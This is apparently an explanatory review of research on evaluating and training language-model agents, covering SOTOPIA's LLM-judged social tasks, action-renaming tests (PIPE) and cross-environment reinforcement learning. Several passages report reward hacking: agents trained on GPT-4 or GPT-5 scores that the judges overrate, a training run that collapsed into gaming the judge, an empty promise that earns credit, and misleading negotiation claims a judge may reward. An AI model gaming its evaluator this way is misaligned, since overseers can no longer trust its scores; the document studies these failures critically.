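GPT-4's scores correlated fairly well with human ratings on goal completion and less well on everything else. The correlation for secrets was low partly because agents rarely gave one away, so most scores were zero and a few disagreements could pull it down. But GPT-4 was also too lenient about secrets and social rules, often giving higher scores than any human rater. On relationships and believability, the human raters agreed so little with each other that there was no firm human standard to compare GPT-4 against.

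A correlation also doesn't measure whether GPT-4's scores are too high overall. If GPT-4 gave every agent two points too many, its correlation with human ratings would stay the same.

The overall score is a plain average of the seven dimensions, so a perfect agent would get 40/7, or about 5.7. Most later work concentrates on goal completion, and all the scores below are for that dimension.

### GPT-4 and people in 2023

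GPT-4 averaged 7.62 across all partners, compared with 6.45 for GPT-3.5 and 5.38 for Llama 2. An agent's score depends heavily on its partner. In one conversation, GPT-4 had to find out whether it and Llama 2 had a mutual friend, but failed because Llama 2 kept ignoring the question.

The researchers then picked the 20 tasks that were hardest for GPT-4 and recruited people to play the characters, without telling them whether their partner was a person or a model. GPT-4 scored 4.85 when talking to people. People scored 5.95 when talking to GPT-4 and 6.15 when talking to each other. GPT-4 assigned these scores itself, but human raters also scored people higher, giving GPT-4 5.25, people talking to GPT-4 6.53, and people talking to each other 6.05.

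The comparison favours people somewhat, because the researchers chose tasks on which GPT-4 did badly. In the human ratings, people talking to each other weren't significantly better than GPT-4. GPT-4 was also the June 2023 version, so the result is mainly of historical interest. The styles differed clearly, though, with GPT-4 using 45.5 words per turn and people using 16.8. When two characters disagreed about what music to play, GPT-4 tended to suggest that each choose a few songs, while people held out for what they wanted.

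### When one model writes both sides

Having one model write a whole conversation takes less compute than running two agents. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, tested how this affects the results, using SOTOPIA's scenarios with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. In the first setting, one model saw both goals and wrote all the dialogue. In the second, two agents had private goals as usual. In the third, two agents could each see the other's goal and secret.

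Separate agents with private information had the lowest goal scores. Letting the agents see each other's information closed the gap with the single writer when the task was to find a mutual friend, but not when it was to agree on a price. The single writer's characters always reached a deal, while separate agents tended to leave if a deal looked unlikely. So besides having extra information, the single writer could make the seller give in. Leaving can be sensible when neither side will move, so a high rate of agreement is poor evidence of bargaining skill.

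Human raters found the single writer's dialogue more natural, but training GPT-3.5 on 1,252 of these dialogues made it only a little better at talking to a separate agent.

### Training an agent to please the judge

*SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4's goal scores to select training data for Mistral-7B, a small open model. The model first learned to imitate conversations in which GPT-4 had played the characters and scored well. It then trained on the best-scoring of its own conversations. GPT-4 and human raters both scored 28 conversations per model on hard scenarios.

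| Agent | GPT-4's score | Human score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| After imitating GPT-4 | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 |
| After also training on its own conversations | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |

Training raised the small model's score by 2.46 points when GPT-4 was the judge, which brought it almost level with GPT-4's own score. When humans judged, the gain was 1.40 points and the model remained about a point behind GPT-4. That gap could be chance, since there were only 28 conversations, but the trend in the final column supports the researchers' conclusion that GPT-4 overrates agents trained on its ratings.

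One possible explanation is that GPT-4 gives higher scores to text that resembles its own. This can't be the whole reason, because GPT-4 overrated its own conversations by less than half as much. Selection probably matters more, because training keeps the conversations that GPT-4 scores highly, including those it scores too highly.

Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, used reinforcement learning instead of imitation. A conversation gets one score at the end, although a single remark may have decided the outcome. They therefore had GPT-4o read each finished conversation and rate how much each remark contributed, from 0 to 1. The reward for remark t is

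rₜ = G × Aₜ

where G is the score for the whole conversation and Aₜ is the remark's rating. They calculated this separately for goal completion, relationship and knowledge, and averaged the results. A reward model then learned to predict this average from the conversation up to that point. With GPT-4o as the partner, the trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 7.17 on the hard scenarios, against 6.97 for GPT-4o itself. *SAVOIR* (2026) divides the credit among remarks with Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint gain.

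Yu and colleagues argue that their model did not learn to exploit the judge (reward hacking), because its advantage held up with five partner models, five LLM judges and human raters. The human ratings only partly support this. Adding relationship and knowledge to a reward for goal completion raised the model's score from GPT-4o from 7.21 to 7.81, but raised its score from people only from 5.80 to 5.89. Agreement among five language models is weaker evidence than human ratings, since the models may share preferences that people don't have.

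The researchers also note that a misleading claim can win a negotiator a better deal. A judge that scores mainly on the outcome may reward such claims, and the three dimensions in the reward don't include social rules. However, the researchers report that the trained model remained safe in separate tests.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained small models to choose how much to reason before each remark, from not at all to simulating several strategies. The table shows the goal scores GPT-4o gave them on the hard scenarios.

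| Model | Talking to a copy of itself | Talking to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B after training | 8.06 | 7.68 |
| GPT-4o | 6.97 | 6.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 6.21 | 5.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.86 | 6.20 |
| OpenAI o1 | 5.69 | 6.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.67 | 6.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 5.11 | 6.21 |

Oddly, an untrained 7-billion-parameter model beat o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the first column. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning models' thinking, which they say neglected social goals and repeated itself. But o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gained about a point when the partner was GPT-4o, so the pairing also matters. The score may partly measure willingness to compromise, since two agreeable bargainers may split the difference and both earn partial credit, while two stubborn ones may reach no deal.

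Human raters preferred the trained model to three models trained by other methods, but they didn't compare it with GPT-4o or the reasoning models. Only GPT-4o's evaluations support the trained model's large lead over those models.

In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained one model by having it play both characters, each with its own private instructions. The reward was GPT-5's score for each finished conversation. Without safeguards, training collapsed into severe reward hacking, partly because a bad remark still earned credit if the conversation ended well. The researchers therefore had GPT-5 check each remark for faults such as repeating the game's instructions or mixing languages, and stopped training when too many remarks failed this check.

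The resulting model was good at compromise, which Jiang and colleagues link to the partial credit the judge gives for it. In one scenario, Alex wants fried chicken tonight and Sam wants to keep eating healthily. The model, playing Alex, suggested fried chicken tonight and promised a visit to a salad bar tomorrow. The conversation ended before then, so Alex never had to keep the promise.

### Forty conversations in a row

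*LIFELONG-SOTOPIA* (Goel and Zhu, 2025) puts the same two characters through 40 conversations in sequence, with a memory of the earlier ones, as people would have in ordinary life. In some scenarios this history makes the task harder. For example, a character who has already given to one charity may be reluctant to give to another.

When the memory was a full transcript, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 all became less believable and less successful as the conversations went on. They sometimes confused the current goal with an old one, or their own character with the other character. Replacing each transcript with a summary of 200 to 300 words brought GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 back to nearly perfect scores.

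However, most of those scenarios did not require memory. Goel and Zhu wrote five more that required it. On these, the models' goal scores fell sharply even with the summaries, while people's scores stayed high.

GPT-4, the judge, also had trouble with long histories. It overrated believability in the later conversations, so Goel and Zhu had it look for eight specific faults, such as repeating a sentence or chatting on after both goals were met. Each fault takes 5 points off a score out of 10, and two reduce any score to zero, so the formula probably makes the decline in believability look steeper than it was. The goal scores, which don't have this penalty, also declined.

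### Is this grounding?

The answer depends first on what counts as the state. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues define it as the task plus the conversation history. By this definition, an action only adds text to other text, which hardly changes a state that exists apart from the model's words. Yu and colleagues also include things the agent can't observe, such as the partner's goals, beliefs and emotions, and the agent's remarks affect how these develop.

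There are good reasons for the broader view. A seller who has heard an offer of $95 is unlikely to then accept $85, and a friend who has learned a secret can't unlearn it. These facts about another party limit what the agent can do next. A commitment made in words still counts, since that is how people make most of their promises. The experiment with a single writer also suggests that the hidden goal matters, since agents did worse when they had to discover it, much as a web agent does worse when it can't find the right page.

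One objection, though not a decisive one, is that a simulated seller doesn't keep beliefs anywhere. On every turn, the software gives the model the seller's profile and the transcript, and the model generates the next line. If a tester reran a turn, the seller might refuse an offer it had just accepted. But people are unpredictable too, and the seller's private goal stays fixed throughout.

The scoring is a bigger problem. One language model produces the partner's reactions, another scores them, and no record outside the models can show that either is wrong. Alex's promise of a salad, for example, can earn credit even though there will never be a salad. The results from SOTOPIA-π suggest that this problem also arises in practice. When researchers trained on the judge's scores, those scores moved away from human ones.

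SOTOPIA therefore meets the second condition for a grounded environment, because what the agent observes depends on the partner's hidden goal. It arguably meets the first, but it fails the third, because the verdict is an opinion about the transcript. Some scenarios could easily be improved by having a program find the agreed price of the chair, for example, and compare it with $80 and $90.

Jiang and colleagues also trained a model on Werewolf, a game in which a few players, the werewolves, hide their identity and the rest try to vote them out. The rules determine who wins, so the reward doesn't depend on a person's or model's opinion of how well anybody spoke. Training raised the werewolves' win rate from about 55% to 72%. This is firmer evidence of improvement than a higher score from GPT-5, though it shows only that the model got better at deceiving other language models.

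Human partners would give reactions that no model generated. A researcher could also ask the seller privately whether they trusted the buyer, instead of having a judge guess from the transcript. But the people in SOTOPIA's experiments were playing roles too. Someone told to want $90 for an imaginary chair loses nothing by taking $70, and may do so just to finish the task.

Binding transactions would give agents a reason to resist. Suppose the seller keeps every dollar above $70, the buyer keeps whatever is left of a $100 budget, and the software transfers the money once both confirm a price. An agent could no longer hand over $850 that it doesn't have, and the two balances would show how well each side did. This works only for goals that can be measured in money or goods. If the goal is to be forgiven by a friend, the best available evidence might be how the friend behaves the next time they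 meet.

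## The PIPE experiments: renaming the actions an agent was trained on

An agent trained on hundreds of shopping sessions may have learned what the shop's actions do, or only which words usually come next. Its score can't show which if the test uses the same action names as the training data. In February 2026, Gu and colleagues published PIPE (Perturb Interface Protocol for Evaluation), which tests for the difference by renaming an environment's actions while keeping the tasks, the effects of each action and, in principle, the descriptions of what each action does.

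### How PIPE rewrites an action

In AgentBench's version of WebShop, an agent can only search or click. To choose a shirt size, it writes the first line below. PIPE replaces the action's name with a synonym (the second line) or a meaningless symbol (the third).

- `click[xx-large]`
- `select[xx-large]`
- `z2[xx-large]`

The shop runs unmodified. Software between the agent and the shop puts the new names into the prompt and the observations, and translates the agent's actions back into the old names. If the agent uses an old name, the software rejects the action.

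PIPE sometimes changes the format around an action instead of the action itself. In AgentBench's household tasks, it renames the label `ACTION` to `MOVE` but keeps commands such as "go to". In the database tasks, it renames `Operation` to `Execute` and leaves the SQL unchanged.

The rewriting sometimes makes the action descriptions unclear. In TextCraft, a text game based on Minecraft, the symbol version replaces the word "inventory" everywhere, so the agent reads in its prompt that it can "look-up the game z2 by z2". An agent that fails in this version may simply not have enough information.

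### AgentInstruct, AgentLM and Agent-FLAN

Gu and colleagues wanted to test trajectory fine-tuning, which means training a model on a stronger model's attempts. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (*AgentTuning*, 2023) had built a dataset for this called AgentInstruct. They had GPT-4 attempt most of the tasks, which came from six AgentBench environments, and write a thought before each action. They kept only perfect attempts, except in web browsing, where they accepted a reward of two thirds. The 35,341 instructions yielded 1,866 usable trajectories, 351 of them from WebShop.

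They then made the AgentLM models by fine-tuning three sizes of Llama 2, an open model from 2023, on a mix of 20% trajectories and 80% ordinary chatbot conversations. The 13-billion-parameter model's WebShop score rose from 7.2 to 70.8, and the 70-billion-parameter model's success rate on database tasks rose from 9.3% to 37.7%.

Earlier results already suggested that the trajectories taught something narrow. On six environments outside the training data, the smallest model's overall score fell from 0.38 to 0.09 after training on trajectories alone. When it was trained on conversations alone instead, it scored 0.64, and with the mix it scored 0.67, so the conversations seem to account for nearly all of its improvement on these environments. The largest model did benefit from training on both.

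Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-FLAN*, suspected that models were learning the format of the trajectories faster than the reasoning. During training, the model's error on the formatted parts quickly became low while its error on the content stayed high. They therefore rewrote 90% of the data as ordinary conversation and trained Llama 2 on the result.

### What happened to the scores

Gu and colleagues tested these models on AgentBench. For ten environments from a second collection, AgentGym, they fine-tuned four newer models themselves, which brought the total to 16 environments. The next table gives some of the AgentBench results. (Their own tables call the 13-billion-parameter model AgentLM-14b.)

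| Environment | Model | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | AgentLM-7B | 55.2 | 1.25 | 2.4 |
| WebShop | AgentLM-13B | 61.2 | 4.44 | 3.08 |
| WebShop | AgentLM-70B | 50.2 | 2.33 | 0 |
| WebShop | Agent-FLAN | 46.1 | 13.6 | 0 |
| WebShop | GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| WebShop | GPT-5-mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.25 |
| Database | AgentLM-7B | 24.0 | 31.7 | 27.0 |
| Database | AgentLM-13B | 38.0 | 38.3 | 38.3 |
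| Database | AgentLM-70B | 42.0 | 2.0 | 13.3 |
| Database | Agent-FLAN | 28.3 | 29.3 | 26.3 |

Renaming the actions returned AgentLM-13B's WebShop score to roughly the 7.2 that Llama 2 had scored before training. It also erased roughly all of AgentLM-70B's gain on the database tasks. GPT-3.5 did slightly better on WebShop with the new names, so the site was still usable.

In one transcript from the AgentGym tests, an agent is looking for a men's dress shirt in a version of the shop where `click` has been renamed `press`. It writes `click[delft]`, and the software replies that `click` is invalid and that it should use `press`. The agent then writes `click[xx-large]`. It may well have picked the right colour and size, but the shop registered neither choice.

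Calls using the old action names were common in some environments. In SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory, the smallest of the four newer models (Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters) used old names 13.2 times per task after training, up from 0.15 before.

The AgentGym results are less extreme overall. Here are the scores of Qwen3-8B, an open model from 2025, before and after fine-tuning on AgentGym's trajectories.

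| Environment | Training | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Before | 10.8 | 13.3 | 14.6 |
| WebShop | After | 86.4 | 80.4 | 84.7 |
| SciWorld | Before | 60.1 | 55.3 | 50.8 |
| SciWorld | After | 86.2 | 67.1 | 59.5 |
| Household (ALFWorld) | Before | 46.0 | 47.0 | 52.0 |
| Household (ALFWorld) | After | 51.0 | 36.5 | 37.5 |

With renamed actions, the model kept almost all of its gain from training on shopping tasks and part of its gain on laboratory tasks. On household tasks, training helped a little with the original names and made performance worse with any others. A developer who looked only at scores with the original names would conclude that training had worked on all three kinds of task.

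It is hard to say why renaming WebShop's actions sharply lowered AgentLM's score but not Qwen3-8B's. AgentGym has 3,930 shopping trajectories, eleven times as many as AgentInstruct, and Qwen3-8B is two years newer than AgentLM's base model. The choice of synonyms doesn't explain the difference. In *One Task, Many Interfaces*, Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) gave AgentLM-7B AgentGym's synonyms, "find" and "press", and its score still fell from 78.9 to 5.5.

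### Interface Reliance

A drop in score doesn't directly measure how much an agent prefers the names it learned. For that, Gu and colleagues offered the agent both names for every action, told it they were equivalent, and counted which it used. They ran each test twice, with the old or the new names listed first, and averaged the results. Interface Reliance (IR) over K tasks is

IR = exp( (1/K) × Σₖ log[ (oₖ + α) / (sₖ + α) ] )

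where oₖ and sₖ are the numbers of times the agent used old names and synonyms in task k, and α, usually 1, prevents division by zero. An IR of 1 means no preference, and an IR of 3 means that the agent used the old names about three times as often.

The logarithm keeps one long task from dominating IR. Suppose an agent uses a synonym once in one task and an old name 20 times in another. The two ratios are 1/2 and 21. Their ordinary average is 10.75, but IR is their geometric mean, √(0.5 × 21), or about 3.2.

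AgentLM-13B had an IR of 15.5 on AgentBench's household tasks, while GPT-3.5's was 0.96. In SciWorld, training raised Qwen3-8B's IR from 0.53 to 2.65. But AgentLM-13B's IR on WebShop was exactly 1.00, even though its score there collapsed when the actions were renamed. Perhaps it uses either name when it can see both, and fails only when the old one is missing. Or it may have made hardly any recognisable calls in this test, since a task with no calls of either kind gives (0 + 1)/(0 + 1) = 1. Measuring IR is therefore a poor substitute for testing a model with the old names removed.

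The measure is more useful for following one model through training. Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on AgentInstruct for eight passes through the data. On the database tasks, early training raised the original score and IR but lowered the scores under new names. With more training, the scores under new names recovered and IR fell slightly. The recovery was weaker in the shell environment. In a separate eight-pass run on SciWorld's trajectories, the scores under new names did not recover, and the gap between them and the original score persisted to the end. A developer who stopped training at an early peak in the original score could end up with an unusually brittle model.

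### Does a lower score mean the agent didn't understand?

The WebShop results are strong evidence that AgentLM's skill depended on the interface. It is less clear whether they show that it had no idea what clicking does. The agent may have been like a typist on a foreign keyboard, who hits the wrong keys for a while but still knows what the letters mean. But a typist would notice the errors, while the agent repeated `click` after the software had specified what to write.

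Some models' scores fell even though they had no known fine-tuning on trajectories. GPT-5-mini's score on WebShop dropped from 36.2 to 1.25 when symbols replaced the action names. On AgentGym's version of WebShop, its score dropped from 21.9 to about 7 with either synonyms or symbols. Gu and colleagues count the model as untrained on trajectories, but OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so it might have been trained on similar tools. The symbols might also be confusing in themselves, so the synonym results are better evidence of memorisation than the symbol results.

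The AgentBench comparison also lacks a control, because Gu and colleagues compared AgentLM with OpenAI's models but didn't test the original Llama 2 with the actions renamed. The AgentGym experiments include a proper before-and-after comparison, and the effects there are smaller.

The 7-billion-parameter version of AgentLM completed 84% of household tasks in Zeng and colleagues' tests but only 5% in Gu and colleagues' tests with the original names, so something besides renaming also affected it. Gu and colleagues' prompt or software may have differed from what the model was trained on.

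A steady score doesn't always indicate understanding either. Agent-FLAN looks robust on the household tasks only because it scored 0 with the original names, so renaming couldn't lower its score. Fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-8B's success at a text maze from 80% to 16% with the original names, so unfamiliar names can't have caused that drop. Renaming then made little difference.

AgentLM-7B and AgentLM-13B, however, held steady on the database tasks at respectable scores, while the 70-billion-parameter model, trained on the same data, collapsed. Gu and colleagues suggest that models learn what actions mean when an environment has few actions and many examples, and take shortcuts when it has many actions and few examples. This explanation fits SciWorld, which has 26 actions. It doesn't fit WebShop, which has only two actions but the largest drops in score, or AgentGym's weather environment, which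 has 19 tools but only modest drops, though those figures are rough because they come from 20 test tasks.

A more controlled experiment also found a smaller effect. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to look up places in Beijing with 12 tools, then gave one tool at a time a random name such as `Tool_a2fb`. The model trained by imitation kept 73–83% of its accuracy and the untrained model kept 74–79%, so imitation had not increased the share lost. Even with a renamed tool, the imitation-trained model was more than twice as accurate as the untrained one. A model trained by reinforcement learning kept 87–99% of its accuracy. Renaming one tool in 12 is much milder than renaming them all, so these results don't contradict the collapse on WebShop, but they make it unlikely that imitation always causes such a collapse.

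### Memorised interfaces and failed transfer

If an agent has memorised an interface, it should also do badly in new environments, where the commands are different. In *AgentRefine*, Fu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 on Agent-FLAN's data. The fine-tuned model completed 67.2% of the household tasks in ALFWorld, which was in the training data, while Meta's instruction-tuned version completed 22.4%. In SciWorld, which was not in the training data, the fine-tuned model completed only 1.1% of tasks, compared with 7.8% for Meta's version. Once the fine-tuned model made an error in a new environment, it tended to repeat the error regardless of the environment's response.

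Memorisation would produce this result, but SciWorld also requires different knowledge and longer plans, so an agent could interpret every command correctly and still fail to run the experiment. PIPE can isolate the effect of the interface because it keeps the task fixed. If renaming alone reproduces most of a model's drop in performance, the interface is a good explanation. If the model performs well with new names but fails in a new environment, the failure has another cause.

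### The age and size of the models

AgentLM and Agent-FLAN are built on Llama 2, a 2023 model that could do almost nothing in these environments before training. *AgentBank* (2024) found that Llama 2 gained much more from trajectory fine-tuning than the stronger Mistral and Llama 3 did. A weak model has more to learn from the trajectories, and may have little general skill with tools to rely on when the actions are renamed.

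Newer models seem less sensitive. Tajdini and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning to two small Qwen models, then introduced typos, misleading duplicate tools, and cheaper or faster alternatives. The older Qwen2.5-3B lost 32.7 percentage points of accuracy on average, and Qwen3.5-4B lost 8.4. The newer model is also slightly larger and had already been trained in tool use, so age is only part of the difference.

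Size alone does not protect a model against renamed actions, as AgentLM-70B shows. But the largest of the newer models that Gu and colleagues fine-tuned has 14 billion parameters, and none of these experiments tests a leading commercial model of late 2026, so they do not show that such a model fails when a shop renames a button.

### Training on more than one set of names

One remedy is to vary the names during training, and there is reasonable evidence that it works. Lv and colleagues tested it on tasks in which a tool keeps its familiar name, but its description forbids the old use and another tool does the job. Their imitation-trained model lost 50.4% of its accuracy. The loss was 14.9% when the training data included reworded tool names and documentation, and 4.1% when the data also included impossible tasks and unexpected replies from tools.

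Agent-FLAN's conversational data is a weaker remedy. It may have helped on the database tasks, but the model still lost most of its WebShop score when the actions were renamed with synonyms and all of it when they were replaced with symbols.

Varied names don't force a model to treat equivalent tools alike, since it could learn a separate habit for each set. Tajdini and colleagues therefore compare the model's choices under two sets of names and add a penalty for any difference:

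D(p ‖ q) = Σₐ p(a) × log[ p(a) / q(a) ]

Here q(a) is the probability that the model chooses tool a when the tools have standard neutral names such as `function_01`, and p(a) is the probability that it chooses the same tool under different names. The penalty is zero when the two sets of probabilities match.

After this training, AgentLM-7B scored 76.0 on WebShop with the actions renamed "find" and "press", up from 5.5. On Qwen2.5-3B, however, most of the benefit came from varied interfaces and neutral names. Together they raised average accuracy under unfamiliar changes from 40.6% to 54.2%, and adding the penalty raised it to 56.1%.

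One result in the same study doesn't fit well with the simplest reading of PIPE. Before any extra training, AgentLM-7B scored 75.7 on WebShop with neutral action names but 2.4 with Gu and colleagues' `z1` and `z2`, although the neutral names mean no more than those do. The software around the model may explain the difference. Tajdini and colleagues' adapter also renames the actions in earlier turns of the conversation, and if it accepted the old names, which PIPE rejects, the model could have succeeded by continuing to use them.

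Names can still mislead a model after the extra training. When Tajdini and colleagues swapped the two names, so that each suggested the other action, AgentLM-7B scored zero both before and after that training. They therefore keep the adapter in use after training, so the model sees only neutral names and has to rely on the descriptions.

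## Training in one environment and testing in others

PIPE gives an agent new words for familiar actions but keeps the tasks the same. Moving from a web shop to a household is a bigger change, because the goals, the observations and the knowledge the agent needs all differ. Developers can usually build only a few training environments, so it matters how much of an agent's improvement carries over to environments it wasn't trained in.

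Xi and colleagues, at Fudan University and the Chinese delivery company Meituan, tested this in March 2026 with two open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. They trained each model by reinforcement learning in one of five text environments, then tested it in all five. Three were WebShop, ALFWorld's household tasks and the crafting game TextCraft. The other two were SearchQA, where the agent answers questions using a search engine, and BabyAI, where it moves around a grid of rooms to find and handle objects.

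The model makes eight attempts at each training task. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compares each attempt with the group's average:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Here Rᵢ is the reward for attempt i and Aᵢ is its advantage. Training makes the actions in an attempt more probable if it has a positive advantage and less probable if it has a negative one. If two of the eight attempts earn a reward of 1 for succeeding, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has −0.58. If all eight fail, their rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. A model that never succeeds in an environment therefore needs some other kind of training first.

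### Large gains at home, small gains elsewhere

The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's scores before training and after training in each environment.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
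| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

The smaller model gained an average of 51 points in the environment where it trained, and the larger one gained 41. In the other environments, they gained 3.3 and 3.4 points, respectively.

Even 3.4 points overstates how well the larger model generalized, because over 60% of its held-out improvement came in BabyAI. The model's average held-out change was about zero in SearchQA and slightly negative in ALFWorld. Xi and colleagues note that BabyAI and TextCraft require little background knowledge, while ALFWorld and SearchQA require actions in a strict format and give little feedback.

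Skills carried over much better within one environment. When the larger model trained on only the easier half of WebShop's tasks, its score on the harder half rose from 17.4 to 77.5.

The researchers also had GPT-5-mini sort failed attempts by cause. In WebShop, forgetting or contradicting earlier steps caused 4.3% of failures for agents trained there and 21.9% for agents trained elsewhere.

### Why search helped shopping and BabyAI hurt it

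Training in SearchQA raised the larger model's WebShop score by 18.5 points, the largest gain on a held-out environment in the table. Both environments require the agent to write a query and pick out what matters from a long page of results. In one example, the untrained model pasted the whole shopping instruction into the search box, got many irrelevant products and bought something from the wrong category. The model trained in SearchQA searched for the key details and found the right item.

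The untrained model seems to have chosen badly among the search results, as well as pasting the instruction into the search box. It scored 28.6, while a fixed rule that WebShop's developers tested, which also pastes the instruction and then buys the first result, averaged 45.6. The search-trained model scored 47.1. The rule and the models may have been tested on different products and instructions.

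Training on BabyAI had the opposite effect, cutting the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Every BabyAI observation includes a list of valid actions, such as "turn left" and "pickup red key 1". Xi and colleagues conclude that the agent came to depend on this list and planned less for itself, so it struggled to produce valid actions in environments without one.

That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the same training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4. The larger model's drop doesn't look like the result of a single unlucky run, because its WebShop score also fell when BabyAI training followed training in TextCraft (from 38.3 to 23.0) or ALFWorld (from 34.3 to 25.7). Training in BabyAI with the list removed would test the explanation directly.

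### Training in several environments

Xi and colleagues also trained the larger model in one environment and then in a second, for all 20 ordered pairs. Its score in the first environment fell only slightly, by an average of 2.0 points. The researchers write that its score in the second matched or exceeded that of a model trained only there, but their final scores show it was lower in 15 of the 20 pairs, and the average shortfall was 2.3 points.

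The order of training affected performance in environments outside the pair. Training in BabyAI and then SearchQA gave scores 15.6 points higher on TextCraft and 10 points higher on ALFWorld than the reverse order. Xi and colleagues suggest that it helps to start with the easier environment. But the reverse order gave a score almost 11 points higher on WebShop, so this can't be a general rule.

Finally, they trained the model in all five environments, either one after another or on a shuffled mixture of tasks. Both methods worked about equally well. This is useful to developers who can build every environment an agent will face, because they can add a new one without restarting the training. The results don't show how the agent would do in an environment it wasn't trained in.

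### Meta's study of what predicts transfer

Researchers at Meta had published a less encouraging result in January 2026. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B in one of four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, the simulated laboratory SciWorld, or Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box across a grid without getting it stuck.

The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so the researchers prepared two starting versions. They gave one 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop and warmed up the other by training it to imitate expert trajectories from SciWorld and a smaller number of model-generated ones from ALFWorld and WebShop. The table shows success rates (%) for the warmed-up version before and after reinforcement learning in each environment.

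| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up only | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

All 12 held-out scores fell, by an average of about four points. Training in SciWorld lowered scores the least, followed by Sokoban, WebShop and ALFWorld.

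Liu and colleagues identified two properties that could explain this ranking. The first is the amount of information in each state, which they measured by counting characters. ALFWorld's states averaged 1,572 characters, while the others averaged between 2,851 and 3,114. The second is the difficulty of planning, which they measured by the average number of steps per attempt, counting each failed attempt as 50 steps. WebShop averaged 33.9 steps and the others between 42.0 and 44.0.

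Realism predicted transfer less well. A model trained on Sokoban's abstract grid kept more of its SciWorld score than one trained in ALFWorld, even though ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve moving and using everyday objects.

The researchers trained in Sokoban for twice as long to check whether it had done less damage only because the model learned less from it. The gain there reached 68 points, and Sokoban still ranked above WebShop and ALFWorld.

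With only four environments, though, many pairs of properties would fit the ranking. The measures are also crude. Listing every object in the printed Sokoban puzzle takes about 400 characters, so the average of 3,114 characters seems to be mostly rules and instructions that never change. The step count partly measures how often the model failed. Liu and colleagues call this evidence indicative, not conclusive.

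### Irrelevant details, warm-up and reasoning

They then varied the amount of information directly by adding details irrelevant to the goal in about half of the training attempts. ALFWorld's rooms gained objects such as a dusty bowl, and WebShop's pages gained advertisements. The tasks, actions and rewards stayed the same.

The added details improved 11 of 15 held-out scores. The warmed-up model trained in WebShop, for example, scored 25.8% in ALFWorld with the details and 17.0% without them. But 14 of the 15 scores were still lower than before reinforcement learning, so the method mostly made the declines smaller. The experiment also can't show that rich information helps in general, because all the added details were useless and the model may have just learned to ignore distractions.

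The warm-up limited the loss of performance in the environments it covered. After training in Sokoban, the version without the warm-up fell from 34.4% to 15.0% in WebShop, while the warmed-up version fell only from 38.3% to 34.0%. The effect was reversed in Sokoban, which the warm-up did not cover. After training in WebShop, the version without the warm-up barely changed in Sokoban (12.5% to 12.8%), while the warmed-up version fell from 14.1% to 9.0%.

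Step-by-step reasoning mattered most for the model trained in ALFWorld. The warmed-up version scored 30.5% in WebShop when it reasoned before each action and 1.0% when it did not. Without the warm-up, turning reasoning off raised the ALFWorld score from 73% to 77%, so a developer who tested only in ALFWorld might have concluded that reasoning was unnecessary. Liu and colleagues think that reasoning discourages the model from relying on shortcuts specific to one environment. However, they turned it off in both training and testing, so the lower WebShop score may come partly from having to act in an unfamiliar environment without reasoning. Reasoning also didn't always help in new environments, since a model trained in WebShop without the warm-up did better in Sokoban when it didn't reason.

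### Why one study found gains and the other losses

The starting models are probably the main reason. The Qwen models came straight from their developer, so practice in any environment could teach them general habits, such as writing a valid action or carrying on after an error. The Llama versions had already had some of this practice, including in several of the environments that Liu and colleagues count as held-out. Of the four, only Sokoban was new to the warmed-up version. When its SciWorld score fell from 18% to 10%, it was forgetting something it had recently learned rather than failing to apply a skill somewhere new.

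The environments also differed. BabyAI, where the larger Qwen model made most of its held-out gains, was not in Meta's study. Both studies included WebShop and ALFWorld, and their results for that pair differ less. After training in WebShop, the ALFWorld score fell by 2.4 points for the larger Qwen model and by 4.9 for the warmed-up Llama. After training in ALFWorld, however, Qwen's WebShop score rose by 5.7 points, while Llama's fell by 7.8.

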